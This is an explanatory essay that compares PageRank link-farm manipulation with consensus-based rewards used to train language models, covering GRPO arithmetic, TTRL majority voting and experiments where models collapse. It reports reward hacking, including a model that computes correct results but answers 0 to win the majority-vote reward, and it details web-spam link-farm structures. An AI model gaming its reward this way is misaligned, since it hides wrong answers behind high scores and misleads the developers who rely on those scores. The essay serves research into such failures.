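# What search-engine ranking manipulation teaches about gaming graph-based AI reward signals

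## How links become a score and a score becomes a reward

Search engines rank web pages partly by the links between them. A page ranks higher when many other pages link to it, and higher still when those pages rank well. Anyone can publish a page and put links on it, so people who want visitors have built false links for more than twenty years. Search engines have spent about as long trying to discount them.

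Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use related scores in training and evaluation. When they have no answer key, they may score an answer by how many of the model's other answers agree with it, by its position in a graph of similar answers, by the votes of other models, or by a measure learned from citations. A model trained on such a score may learn to raise the score without improving its answers. Experience with web search suggests where to look for this problem, but it doesn't include measurements of language models, and some of the parallels remain inference.

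### Links as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. On the web, each page is a node and each hyperlink is a directed edge, meaning it runs one way. A link from page A to page B counts in B's favor. A centrality is any score computed from a node's position in a graph. The simplest is the number of incoming edges. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) lists more than 300 centralities.

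PageRank is the link-based score that web spammers have most often attacked. It models a surfer who, at each step, follows a random link on the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is its long-run share of the surfer's visits. The probability c, called the damping factor, is usually 0.85. The reset distribution, d, gives the probability that a jump lands on each page. In the ordinary version, all N pages are equally likely, so every entry of d is 1/N.

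To compute the scores, write the links into a transition matrix T, with one row and one column per page. If page i has three outgoing links, row i holds 1/3 in the columns of the three pages it links to and 0 everywhere else. The list of scores, p, then satisfies

p = cT′p + (1 − c)d

where T′ is T with its rows and columns exchanged. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, use this equation with a uniform d. Read for a single page, it has two parts. The page gets a fixed amount, (1 − c)/N, from the random jumps. It also gets something from each page that links to it: that page's own score, times c, divided by the number of links on that page.

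A graph of four pages is small enough to solve by hand. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, use one in which page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to page 3, and page 3 links to both page 2 and page 4. Page 4 has no outgoing links. With c = 0.85 the fixed amount is 0.15/4 = 0.0375, and the matrix equation becomes four ordinary ones:

- p1 = 0.0375
- p2 = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (p1 + p3/2)
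- p3 = 0.0375 + 0.85 × p2
- p4 = 0.0375 + 0.85 × p3/2

The scores of pages 2 and 3 depend on each other, so the equations have to be solved together. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives p2 = 0.0853 + 0.3613 × p2, so p2 = 0.134, and the other scores follow from that. For a graph the size of the web, a program instead starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side, feeds the result back in and repeats, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

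| Page | Incoming links from | Score, uniform resets | Same, rescaled to sum to 1 | Score, all resets on page 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.134 | 0.315 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.151 | 0.356 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.102 | 0.240 | 0.072 |

Page 3 ranks first with one incoming link, ahead of page 2, which has two. Page 3's link comes from page 2, which has a high score and no other outgoing links to split it between. Page 4 also has one incoming link, but it comes from page 3, which splits its score between two pages.

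The uniform scores add up to only 0.424 because page 4 has no outgoing links, so the part of its score that would pass through links is lost at every step. If the surfer always jumps from page 4 instead, the scores become shares of visits, as in the rescaled column. The pages stay in the same order, which is all that matters for ranking.

The last column uses the same links with a different reset distribution. Page 2 now leads, and page 1 has overtaken page 4. If every jump went to page 4, pages 1, 2 and 3 would all score zero, because no path leads from page 4 to them. Whoever runs the ranking chooses d and can use it to bring in outside knowledge, for instance by sending all jumps to a seed set, a small group of pages that people have checked.

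Eigenvector centrality is a simpler relative of PageRank. It makes each node's score proportional to the sum of the scores of the nodes that point to it, without dividing by the number of outgoing links and without random jumps. The formula is x = A′x/λ, where A has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere. The scores x form an eigenvector of A′, a list of numbers that the matrix multiplies by a common factor while keeping their proportions, and λ is the largest such factor. In the four-page graph, λ is 1, page 1 scores zero, and pages 2, 3 and 4 tie. Because page 1 scores zero, its link adds nothing to the score of the page it points to. Under PageRank that link does add something, because every page gets a minimum score of 0.0375. Link farms, which are sets of pages that one party controls and links together to lift a target page, rely on that minimum.

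### From a score to a training signal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole outputs, which reinforcement learning calls a policy. During training, the policy produces complete answers, called rollouts. A scoring procedure assigns each rollout a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more probable. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a setup in which the reward comes only at the end of the answer, so every token in a successful answer gets the same credit, including those in steps that were wrong or useless.

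The reward can come indirectly from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers, fit a second model to predict those preferences, and then optimize the first model against the second. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the code. A consensus reward depends instead on how far an output agrees with other outputs or judges, without using human preferences, a checker or a known correct answer.

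A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets one by training a separate network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. GRPO is still widely used, according to *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), though many variants change the details.

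If a checker marks two answers in a group of eight as correct, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no training signal, a weakness that *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out. If a majority vote replaced the checker and the six wrong answers happened to be the same, the signs would flip, giving each wrong answer an advantage of about +0.58 and each correct one about −1.73.

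"Group-relative" thus has a narrow meaning. According to *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), each answer's weight in the update depends on the rewards of all the others in its group. With a checker, an answer's reward depends only on whether that answer is right, regardless of the other seven. A consensus reward adds a second dependence because the reward itself also depends on the other answers in the group.

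Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a simplified GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and some other refinements, the update equals an average over all pairs of answers in the group. Each pair contributes half the difference between its two rewards, multiplied by the difference between the parameter changes that would make each answer more probable. Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing, so in the group of eight only 12 of the 28 pairs affect the update. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group therefore changes nothing, and training does not favor a trick that raises the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally. A trick spreads when only some of the rollouts use it.

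Dividing by the standard deviation matters more for graph-based scores than for a checker's zeros and ones. Suppose four answers have centralities of 0.249, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.251. After normalization, the lowest and highest have advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. Scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would produce the same advantages, so a small difference that may be noise affects the policy as strongly as a large one. *Test-time Calibration Learning* drops the division for this reason, because its reward is also continuous and measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The paper made this choice for one kind of continuous reward, and extending it to centralities rests on the arithmetic above rather than on an experiment.

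### Reward hacking and sybils

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which optimization shifts probability toward outputs that do well on the proxy used in training but worse on the true objective, which nobody can observe directly. That definition would exclude a score that rises while quality stays the same, but such cases are worth catching too.

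The pattern follows Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues argue that a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early in training, but that further optimization moves the policy toward unusual outputs, where the proxy was never reliable. They argue that checkers can be gamed too, because a check of the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

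PageRank discards information in much the same way, because a sincere recommendation and a paid one produce the same entry in the transition matrix. Gyöngyi and colleagues give the example of a cluster of sites that link to each other repeatedly. The links may reflect a useful relationship or a plan to inflate rankings, and it is generally hard to tell which.

*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) cites an early study that ranked 100 million web pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation. People manipulated rankings because users look at only the first few results. They did not know the ranking formula, so they tried every signal they believed search engines used: first the words on the page, then links, then links planted in forums and wikis that anyone could edit, then records of what users clicked.

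A policy can learn to game its score without a motive or any understanding of how the score works. The training algorithm samples answers and makes whatever earns a higher reward more frequent, including things no developer thought of. The scoring procedure can also become outdated as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* accounts for this in one version of its method, which keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's newest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

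Sybils are multiple identities that one party controls but a scoring system counts as independent. A thousand web domains with one owner are sybils when a search engine treats their links as a thousand separate recommendations. A group of rollouts is partly similar. The 64 answers are statistically independent draws, because the computer samples each one separately, but they all come from one policy, and a misconception in that policy can turn up in most of them. Counting them as 64 separate pieces of evidence overstates the evidence, even though nobody has forged anything.

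### Who builds the graph, and what holds it in place

How easily someone can inflate a score in a graph depends on who creates the nodes, who creates the edges, how much money or effort each takes to create, and what outside the graph anchors the score.

Anyone can create web pages and choose where they link, so spammers can make both the nodes and the edges of the graph, but they have to pay to do so. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the expenses as domain registration, hosting, hardware and time, and conclude that every spam farm has a maximum size. Income also limits a farm's size. Castillo and Davison report an estimate that in 2005 spammers earned a few dollars per sale through affiliate programs and about six dollars per sale of Viagra, so they needed millions of page views to stay in profit.

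In training, the policy writes the nodes, but the developers decide how many there are and pay for the computing. If the group size is 64, the policy cannot submit 10,000 answers, but it can change the content of the 64. That may be enough to manipulate the score, because in many of these graphs a rule creates the edges from the text, joining two answers if they end in the same result or are similar by some measure. The policy can then create edges just by writing answers that fit the rule. Where another model or a human reader creates the edges, the policy has to influence that judge, which may be harder or may only require different tricks.

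The anchor is easiest to see in the PageRank equation. The first term, cT′p, only passes existing scores around. Score from outside enters only through the second, (1 − c)d, which in ordinary PageRank gives every page the same amount, including spam. Ordinary PageRank therefore assumes that most links are honest. In reinforcement learning, a known solution or a test suite can serve as the anchor. A consensus reward's only anchor is what the model or its judges have already learned. GRPO, as DeepSeek set it up, penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. This slows the drift toward strange outputs but does not correct the reference model's mistakes.

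## How link farms raise a page's PageRank

Ordinary PageRank gives every page a minimum score of (1 − c)/N. Someone who owns a thousand pages therefore starts with a thousand small scores and can use links to move most of that total to one page. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out which arrangement of links does this best.

Their model of a link farm has one target page, which the spammer wants searchers to find, and k boosting pages, which exist only to raise the target's score. The spammer controls every link on these pages. Outside pages may link to the farm too. Each such link passes on the outside page's score divided by the number of links on that page, and these amounts add up to the leakage, λ. The model treats λ as fixed because a spammer can look for more outside links but has little influence over the scores of the pages they come from.

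### A farm with one target

In the best farm, each boosting page has a single link, which goes to the target. The target links back to the boosting pages, and every link from outside leads to the target. If B stands for the combined score of the boosting pages, the PageRank equation gives

- p0 = cλ + cB + (1 − c)/N for the target
- B = cp0 + k(1 − c)/N for the boosting pages together

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for p0 gives the target's score:

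p0 = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

The numerator is what the target would score if it had no outgoing links. The denominator comes from the links back. A surfer on the target moves to a boosting page with probability c and then returns with probability c, so about 72% of the target's score comes back after two clicks, 72% of that comes back after two more, and so on. Together, these returns multiply the numerator by 1/(1 − c²), which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina gave as 3.6 in their conference slides. The target gains as much from linking back to one boosting page as from linking back to all of them.

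With c = 0.85, k = 1,000 and λ = 0, the numerator is 0.15 × 851/N, or about 128/N, and dividing by 0.2775 gives the target a score of about 460/N. The average page scores 1/N if no score is lost through pages without outgoing links, so the target has 460 times the average without any links from outside the farm. Each boosting page has about 0.54/N. The whole farm has 1,001/N, exactly the average for 1,001 pages, so it has gained nothing as a group, but nearly half of its score is now on the target page.

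That fixed total also explains why no other arrangement does better. The farm's total score, T, is at most the sum of (k + 1)(1 − c)/N from random jumps, cλ from outside and cT from the farm's own links, so T can't exceed (k + 1)/N + cλ/(1 − c). The farm reaches this limit only if every page in it has at least one link and none of those links lead outside. Because the model doesn't allow a page to link to itself, the target receives at most c(T − p0) from the boosting pages, plus cλ from outside and (1 − c)/N from random jumps. Solving for p0 gives the formula above as an upper bound.

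To reach the bound, the boosting pages must link only to the target. If one boosting page links to another, some of its score takes an extra step to reach the target, and each step passes on only 85%. Score from an outside link is reduced in the same way if the link points to a boosting page instead of the target.

Each additional boosting page adds the same amount to the target's score, c/((1 + c)N), or 0.46/N. A leakage of λ raises the score as much as λN/(1 − c) boosting pages would. Suppose an outside page has a score of 100/N and ten links, one of which leads to the target. That link supplies a leakage of 10/N, which is equivalent to about 67 boosting pages.

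Spammers may avoid the best structure because its regularity makes it easy to spot. Small departures from it lower the target's PageRank only slightly. If two pages link to a third and only the third links to the target, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculate that the three boost the target as much as 2.7 pages linking to it directly. They apply the same method to an irregular-looking tangle of seven farms and reduce it to a standard one.

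It is less certain how closely real farms followed the model. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that, in their experience, spammers already used all of these structures widely, but *Link Spam Target Detection Using Page Farms* (2009) called the link farm a conceptual notion and found no earlier study of what real ones looked like. The formula holds either way because it follows from the definition of PageRank.

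### Alliances between farms

Two farms can do better together, whether they belong to two spammers or one. Suppose each has 1,000 boosting pages and no leakage. Each target drops its links to its boosting pages and links only to the other target. Nothing now points to the boosting pages, so they fall to the minimum of 0.15/N. Each target receives c times the score of the other target, which equals its own, so

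p0 = cp0 + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and p0 = (ck + 1)/N = 851/N.

| Two farms of 1,000 boosting pages | Each target | Each boosting page | Both farms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, targets have no links | 128/N | 0.15/N | 555/N |
| Separate, targets link back | 460/N | 0.54/N | 2,002/N |
| Allied, targets link only to each other | 851/N | 0.15/N | 2,002/N |

The alliance redistributes score within the two farms, whose combined total is 2,002/N before and after they join. When the farms are separate, more than half of this total sits on boosting pages, which nobody needs to find. Joining the targets leaves only 300/N on those pages, and the rest circulates between the two targets.

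Farms of different sizes can both gain by joining. If the farm with 1,000 boosting pages joins one with 100, the formula for unequal farms predicts that the larger farm's target will rise from 460/N to about 500/N and the smaller one's from 46/N to about 438/N. If every boosting page instead links to both targets, each target gets only the average of the two original scores, so the owner of the larger farm would lose.

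Larger groups can connect their targets in a web ring, where each target links to the next, or in a complete core, where each target links to all the others. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compared the two for ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. By their formulas, the smallest farm's target rises from 460/N alone to about 4,150/N in a complete core. The largest farm's target rises from about 4,595/N to 5,200/N in a complete core but falls to 4,322/N in a ring. Its owner would therefore do better to leave the ring or charge the other owners for staying. In an alliance of two, neither owner ever has a reason to leave.

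The targets' combined score is the same for any set of links that lets a surfer get from each target to every other, but the partners' choice of links determines each target's share. Four farms with 100 boosting pages each can be linked in 1,606 such ways, and a single target's score can range from 32/N to 165/N.

### Getting links from outside

Outside links also help search engines find the farm. A crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, can reach every page of a single farm through one link to the target, because the target links to the rest. If an alliance has no links to its boosting pages, a crawler can't reach them that way. Its owners can point some of their outside links at boosting pages instead, or give each page its own domain, since search engines usually visit every registered domain.

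*Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (Davison, 2005) includes several papers on how spammers worked. In one, a taxonomy of web spam, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide the web into pages the spammer owns, pages the spammer can't change, and other people's pages that accept contributions. The last group includes unmoderated message boards, guest books, wikis and blog comments. A spammer may leave a friendly remark about a story along with a link to a casino. If a moderator doesn't notice, the page passes part of its score to the linked page.

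A honey pot is a useful page, such as a copy of some Unix documentation, to which a spammer has added hidden links to the target. Other sites link to the page because it is useful, and part of their score passes through it to the target. Spammers also got their pages into web directories whose editors checked submissions carelessly, and bought expired domains that old links still pointed to.

These methods differ in whom they have to fool. A honey pot works only if people find its content worth linking to. A blog comment has to get past the blog's owner, if the owner checks, but doesn't have to persuade readers. In another paper in Davison's collection, Mishne, Carmel and Lempel point out that comment spammers don't expect anyone to click. The link is there for the crawler, so the words around it hardly matter.

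Search engines responded by introducing a tag that lets a site mark a link as untrusted, so that the link passes on no score. Many bloggers didn't intend to use it. Yahoo's search blog had announced the tag but wasn't using it when Mishne and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Link bombs and disguised attacks

People can also use links to raise a page they don't control. In a link bomb, many sites link to the page using the same words, so that it comes up in searches for those words. A well-known one made the US president's biography the top result for "miserable failure". Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2018), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, studied how the participants, whom they call attackers, should arrange their links to promote the page, which they call the victim.

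The best arrangement needs no coordination beyond choosing the victim. Each attacker should link to the victim and to nothing else. The authors first work this out for a small web containing only the attackers and the victim, which has no outgoing links. With 1,000 attackers and c = 0.85, their formulas multiply the victim's score by

- 851 if the attackers link only to the victim
- 787 if they also all link to one leading attacker
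- 740 if they also link to each other in a cycle
- 6.6 if every attacker also links to every other attacker

Linking every page to every other therefore works well among the targets of allied farms but terribly among boosting pages. Links between targets keep score among the pages the farms are trying to raise, whereas a boosting page is useful only for the score it sends on. In the last arrangement, each boosting page has 1,000 links, only one of which leads to the target.

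Adalı and colleagues then prove that direct links are best in any larger graph, whatever the other attackers do. They prove this separately for the victim's score and its rank, because an attack that raises the victim's score may also raise a competing page's. The result assumes that the search engine computes PageRank once for the whole web. If it recomputed the scores for each query, using only matching pages, attackers could sometimes do better by linking to other pages too, because those links could bring more of the victim's supporters into the calculation.

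The most effective attackers don't link to each other, so they look like unrelated people who happen to recommend the same page, and the graph shows no organizer to hold responsible. But in simulations with 1,000 pages and ten attackers, linking the attackers in a cycle worked almost as well as direct links on some kinds of random graph. Pages that already ranked high gained less from any attack.

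Attackers may also want to avoid linking to the victim directly. Adalı and colleagues model this by requiring every path from an attacker to the victim to have at least a certain number of links. One optimal strategy is then to link only to a single intermediate page, as close to the victim as the rule allows. Choosing the right page may require a map of the whole web, which few attackers have.

A link farm is a special case of this analysis. The spammer uses the boosting pages for a direct attack on behalf of the target, then chooses the target's own links to bring the surfer back as often as possible. Adalı and colleagues criticize the 2005 farm model for assuming constant leakage. They credit Du, Shi and Zhao's *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* with removing that limitation by letting the spammer control pages outside the farm. That paper also allows for disguises in which boosting pages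 must carry some links to pages other than the target.

### What a site can do with its own links

Honest site owners face a version of the same problem, because they control their outgoing links even if they can't influence who links to them. De Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks*, asked how to arrange those links to maximize the combined PageRank of a site's pages. Without further conditions, the best arrangement has no links out of the site, so a surfer following links never leaves. They considered this solution trivial and likely to attract a penalty, so they required every page to have some path of links to the rest of the web.

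The best site then has its pages in a chain, where each page links forward only to the next one and backward to all earlier ones. The last page has the site's only external link, which should go to a page that links back to the site, if there is one. To leave, a surfer must move forward through the whole chain, with many chances at each step to go back. This maximizes the surfer's visits to the site before the next random jump.

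A new link from outside can lower such a site's combined score. de Kerchove and colleagues give an example with two pages on the site and one outside it. The outside page links to the first page of the site, and the second page has the link that leaves the site. If the outside page also links to the second page, the site's combined score falls from 0.848 to 0.832, because the surfer now sometimes arrives on the page with the link out.

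*On the α-Sensitivity of Nash Equilibria in PageRank-Based Network Reputation Games*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, discusses what happens if every page owner behaves this way. It builds on a model by Hopcroft and Sheldon in which each owner chooses a page's links to maximize that page's PageRank. The best choice is to link only to the pages from which the surfer is most likely to return before the next random jump. If every page can reach every other and no owner can gain by changing their links, then every link is reciprocated. A page loses PageRank by linking to a good source that doesn't link back. In such a web, a search engine can learn from a link what benefits the page's owner, but little about whether the linked page is good.

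In Davison's collection, Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López show that a small group of existing pages can multiply its combined PageRank by at most 1/(1 − c), or about 6.7, by linking to each other. The gain is smaller for pages that are already popular. By their formula, a group that receives a tenth of all links can multiply its score by at most 4.3.

They also simulated collusion on a map of 310,486 real Spanish websites by changing the links in the data and recomputing the scores. They chose 242 sites that a quality agency had certified. With their real links, these sites ranked above 77% of all sites on average. Joining them in a ring raised this to 93%, and linking every one to every other raised it to 99%. These figures cover only the PageRank ranking, which was one of several signals that search engines combined.

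### Why volume is enough

The limit of 6.7 applies only to a group with a fixed number of pages. A spammer can get past it by adding pages, because under a uniform reset distribution every new page adds score. Random jumps give each new page 0.15/N, and if no score leaves the farm, circulation raises this to 1/N. According to Baeza-Yates and colleagues, all 11 manipulated pages that the early study found among the top 20 used links to collect the random-jump score of many pages on one.

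A link farm can raise a page's PageRank without anyone reading the boosting pages or believing what is on them. Honey pots have to attract real recommendations, but a farm with no leakage needs only pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's taxonomy reports that farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years before 2005, but had become very common as the prices of domains and hosting fell.

The attack also depends heavily on the reset distribution, which determines where random jumps land. If they never landed on the farm's pages, the term containing k would disappear and the target would score cλ/(1 − c²), which is zero without leakage. Ranking methods that start from trusted pages rely on this. With uniform resets, a spammer who can pay for 10,000 boosting pages instead of 1,000 raises the target's score from 460/N to 4,595/N.

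## Rewards from majority vote among a model's own answers

When a majority vote among a language model's own answers determines which one is treated as correct, a single policy produces every vote from the start, whereas a search spammer has to build or buy the pages that support a target.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on questions without an answer key, usually the questions of the same test that will later measure it. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, set it up as follows:

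1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer, ignoring the reasoning, and takes the most common result as the label.
3. Each answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 answers, which saves computing.

The updated policy then casts the votes in the next round.

Majority voting can be represented by about the simplest possible consensus graph, in which an edge joins any two answers whose final results match. The graph splits into separate clusters, one per result, and every answer in a cluster is linked to every other. The vote rewards the answers in the largest cluster. Eigenvector centrality would do the same, giving those answers equal scores and all other answers zero. PageRank, however, divides a node's score among its links, so an answer with one match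 would score as high as an answer with thirty.

### Why the vote often helps

A math problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 13 votes and each wrong one gets about three or fewer. The right answer almost always wins the vote, and the update makes the model give it more often.

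Zuo and colleagues report that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On AMC, an easier competition, a smaller model in the same series ended more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training, so it did more than learn to match its initial majority answers. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on a separate set of problems and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. TTRL brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 67.8%, against 67.4% for GRPO with an answer key.

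Some of the gain may come from tidier output. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 25.9% before training, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% and averaged 624 tokens. The gain was 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest, a difference Zuo and colleagues attribute to the model knowing too little about the hard ones.

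Training can work even when the majority vote is often wrong, because a wrong label can still give most answers the correct reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were the same as a correct label would have given. The most common result made up just 16.6% of the answers, so most answers were wrong, didn't match the label, and correctly received a reward of 0.

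That 92% reward accuracy doesn't show that the updates favor right answers. Suppose that out of 64 answers, 10 share a wrong result, 4 are right, and 50 are scattered among other wrong results. The 50 scattered answers correctly get no reward, so reward accuracy is 78%. But after GRPO's normalization, the 10 matching wrong answers have an advantage of +2.32 each and the 4 right ones have −0.43, so the update favors a wrong answer over the right one.

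### How a wrong majority grows

The vote fails when errors don't scatter. Suppose a question has a tempting wrong answer that the model gives 40% of the time. It gives the right answer 30% of the time, and the remaining 30% are scattered. Sampling noise decides some votes, but the wrong answer usually leads:

| Number of votes | Wrong answer leads | Tie | Right answer leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63% | 11% | 26% |
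| 64 | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| 256 | 97% | under 1% | 2% |

Collecting more votes makes things worse. The samples measure which answer the policy prefers, and a larger sample measures it more precisely.

When a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer wins about four in five majority votes among 64 answers. Each win raises its share by an amount that depends on the training settings. If each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.1, one win raises the wrong answer's share to 42% and lowers the right answer's to 29%. The wrong answer then wins 89% of votes. After three wins in a row, the shares are 47% and 26%, and the wrong answer wins 97% of votes. The right answer could catch up by winning the first three votes instead, but the chance of that is under 2%.

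He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a paper that shares several authors with *TTRL*, prove where this process leads. Let p be the probability that the policy's output ends in the majority answer, and let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If training kept the same label and ran until it could gain no more, p would rise to

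p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

A single real update goes only part of the way. The theorem takes the current policy as the reference in each round and makes two assumptions:

- every later vote picks the same answer as the first vote
- every update raises that answer's probability

Then p converges to 1, and the gap shrinks geometrically at the rate e^(−1/β). The final policy produces only outputs that end in the first majority answer, and their relative probabilities are the same as before training.

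He and colleagues say the first assumption holds with enough votes, and they checked both in experiments. The second assumption is slightly too weak as stated, since a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The convergence rate applies to the ideal update, so real training should converge more slowly.

The proof holds whether or not the first majority answer was right. A right answer that leads with 30% of the votes goes to 100%, just as a wrong one that leads with 40% does. He et al. call this sharpening, because training strengthens a preference the model already had.

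Tying the penalty to the original model instead of the latest one would limit the process, because the formula for p* would then give a ceiling. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% could reach at most 64%. With β = 0.001, the ceiling is so close to 100% that the penalty gives practically no protection.

### Collapse in experiments

Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could game a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every math problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues found a model doing almost exactly that. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on 1,024 science questions with 16 votes per question and β = 0.001. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

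At step 846, one question was about preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers got the full reward because all the other rollouts had ended in 0 too.

The theorem doesn't account for this. It covers one question at a time and shows that the policy converges on the answer that led the first vote, but 0 probably didn't lead on both of these questions. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so a habit of ending with 0 creates agreement on all of them at once. That may be easier to learn than a separate wrong answer for each question. The extraction rule also contributes, because only the final result counts as the answer, even though the correct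 one appears a few lines earlier.

A published TTRL score can hide a collapse during training. In *Hi-TTRL*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) saw Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapse under TTRL on Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science and math questions. The vote reward rose to nearly 1 while the reward that correct labels would have given fell to nearly 0. Their results table still lists about 17% accuracy for TTRL on Minerva, up from between 8% and 9% before training, so that score probably comes from earlier in training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) marks the TTRL scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva as peaks before a significant decline.

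He et al. ran the widest tests of how common collapse is and when it begins. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty weight and number of rollouts for the majority vote and for four rewards based on the model's confidence. Nearly all the settings eventually made the model worse. The majority vote was among the slowest to fail, while some of the confidence rewards failed sooner, with very short answers or repetitive text.

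| Model | Training questions | What happened under majority vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 17,000 math problems | collapse by step 40 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same | collapse by step 200 | He and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | same | over 80% of rewards stayed correct | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | same | collapse around step 1,000 | He and colleagues |
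| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 of these problems | collapse in all three runs of 600 steps | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 of these problems | no collapse in three runs of 600 steps | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 science questions | collapse after 500 steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 272 Minerva questions | vote reward near 1, true reward near 0 | Xu and colleagues |

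Training stayed stable on 128 problems but collapsed on every larger set that He and colleagues tried, starting at 512. They suggest that a model trained on few problems learns isolated answers without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512.

They also chose 32 problems on which nearly all the first majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels were correct and the model's answers were nearly unanimous, as expected from the theorem. Yet its scores on two other sets of competition problems improved. So a model can settle on wrong answers to its training questions and still get better at others, at least while the training set is small.

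The boundary between 128 and 512 is not clear-cut. Training on Minerva's 272 questions led to collapse, whereas Zuo and colleagues got good results training on all 500 problems of MATH-500. The model matters too. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with majority voting, but it collapsed on Minerva. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still described the field as lacking a formal framework for when such labels are reliable.

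Developers can't detect a collapse from the vote reward alone. The reward approached 1 both in the stable run on 32 problems, where most answers were right, and in the Minerva run, where almost none were right.

### A link farm without a spammer

Rollouts that share a wrong answer support each other much as the pages of a link farm do. Each rollout gets one vote regardless of the quality of its reasoning, just as ordinary PageRank gives every page a minimum score regardless of its content. A large enough group can therefore win on size alone. This comparison covers only the mechanisms, as none of the experiments above tested an attack or a defense borrowed from web search.

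The policy can't add votes the way a spammer adds pages, but it doesn't need to, because it writes all 64 answers. A search engine can weigh a link farm's links against those from the rest of the web, where most pages belong to other people, but a TTRL vote includes no answers from outside the policy.

A link farm also leaves other people's pages unchanged, whereas each TTRL update changes the model that produces the votes, making the winning answer more likely in every future rollout. Support for a wrong answer can therefore grow from 40% to nearly 100% with no extra effort.

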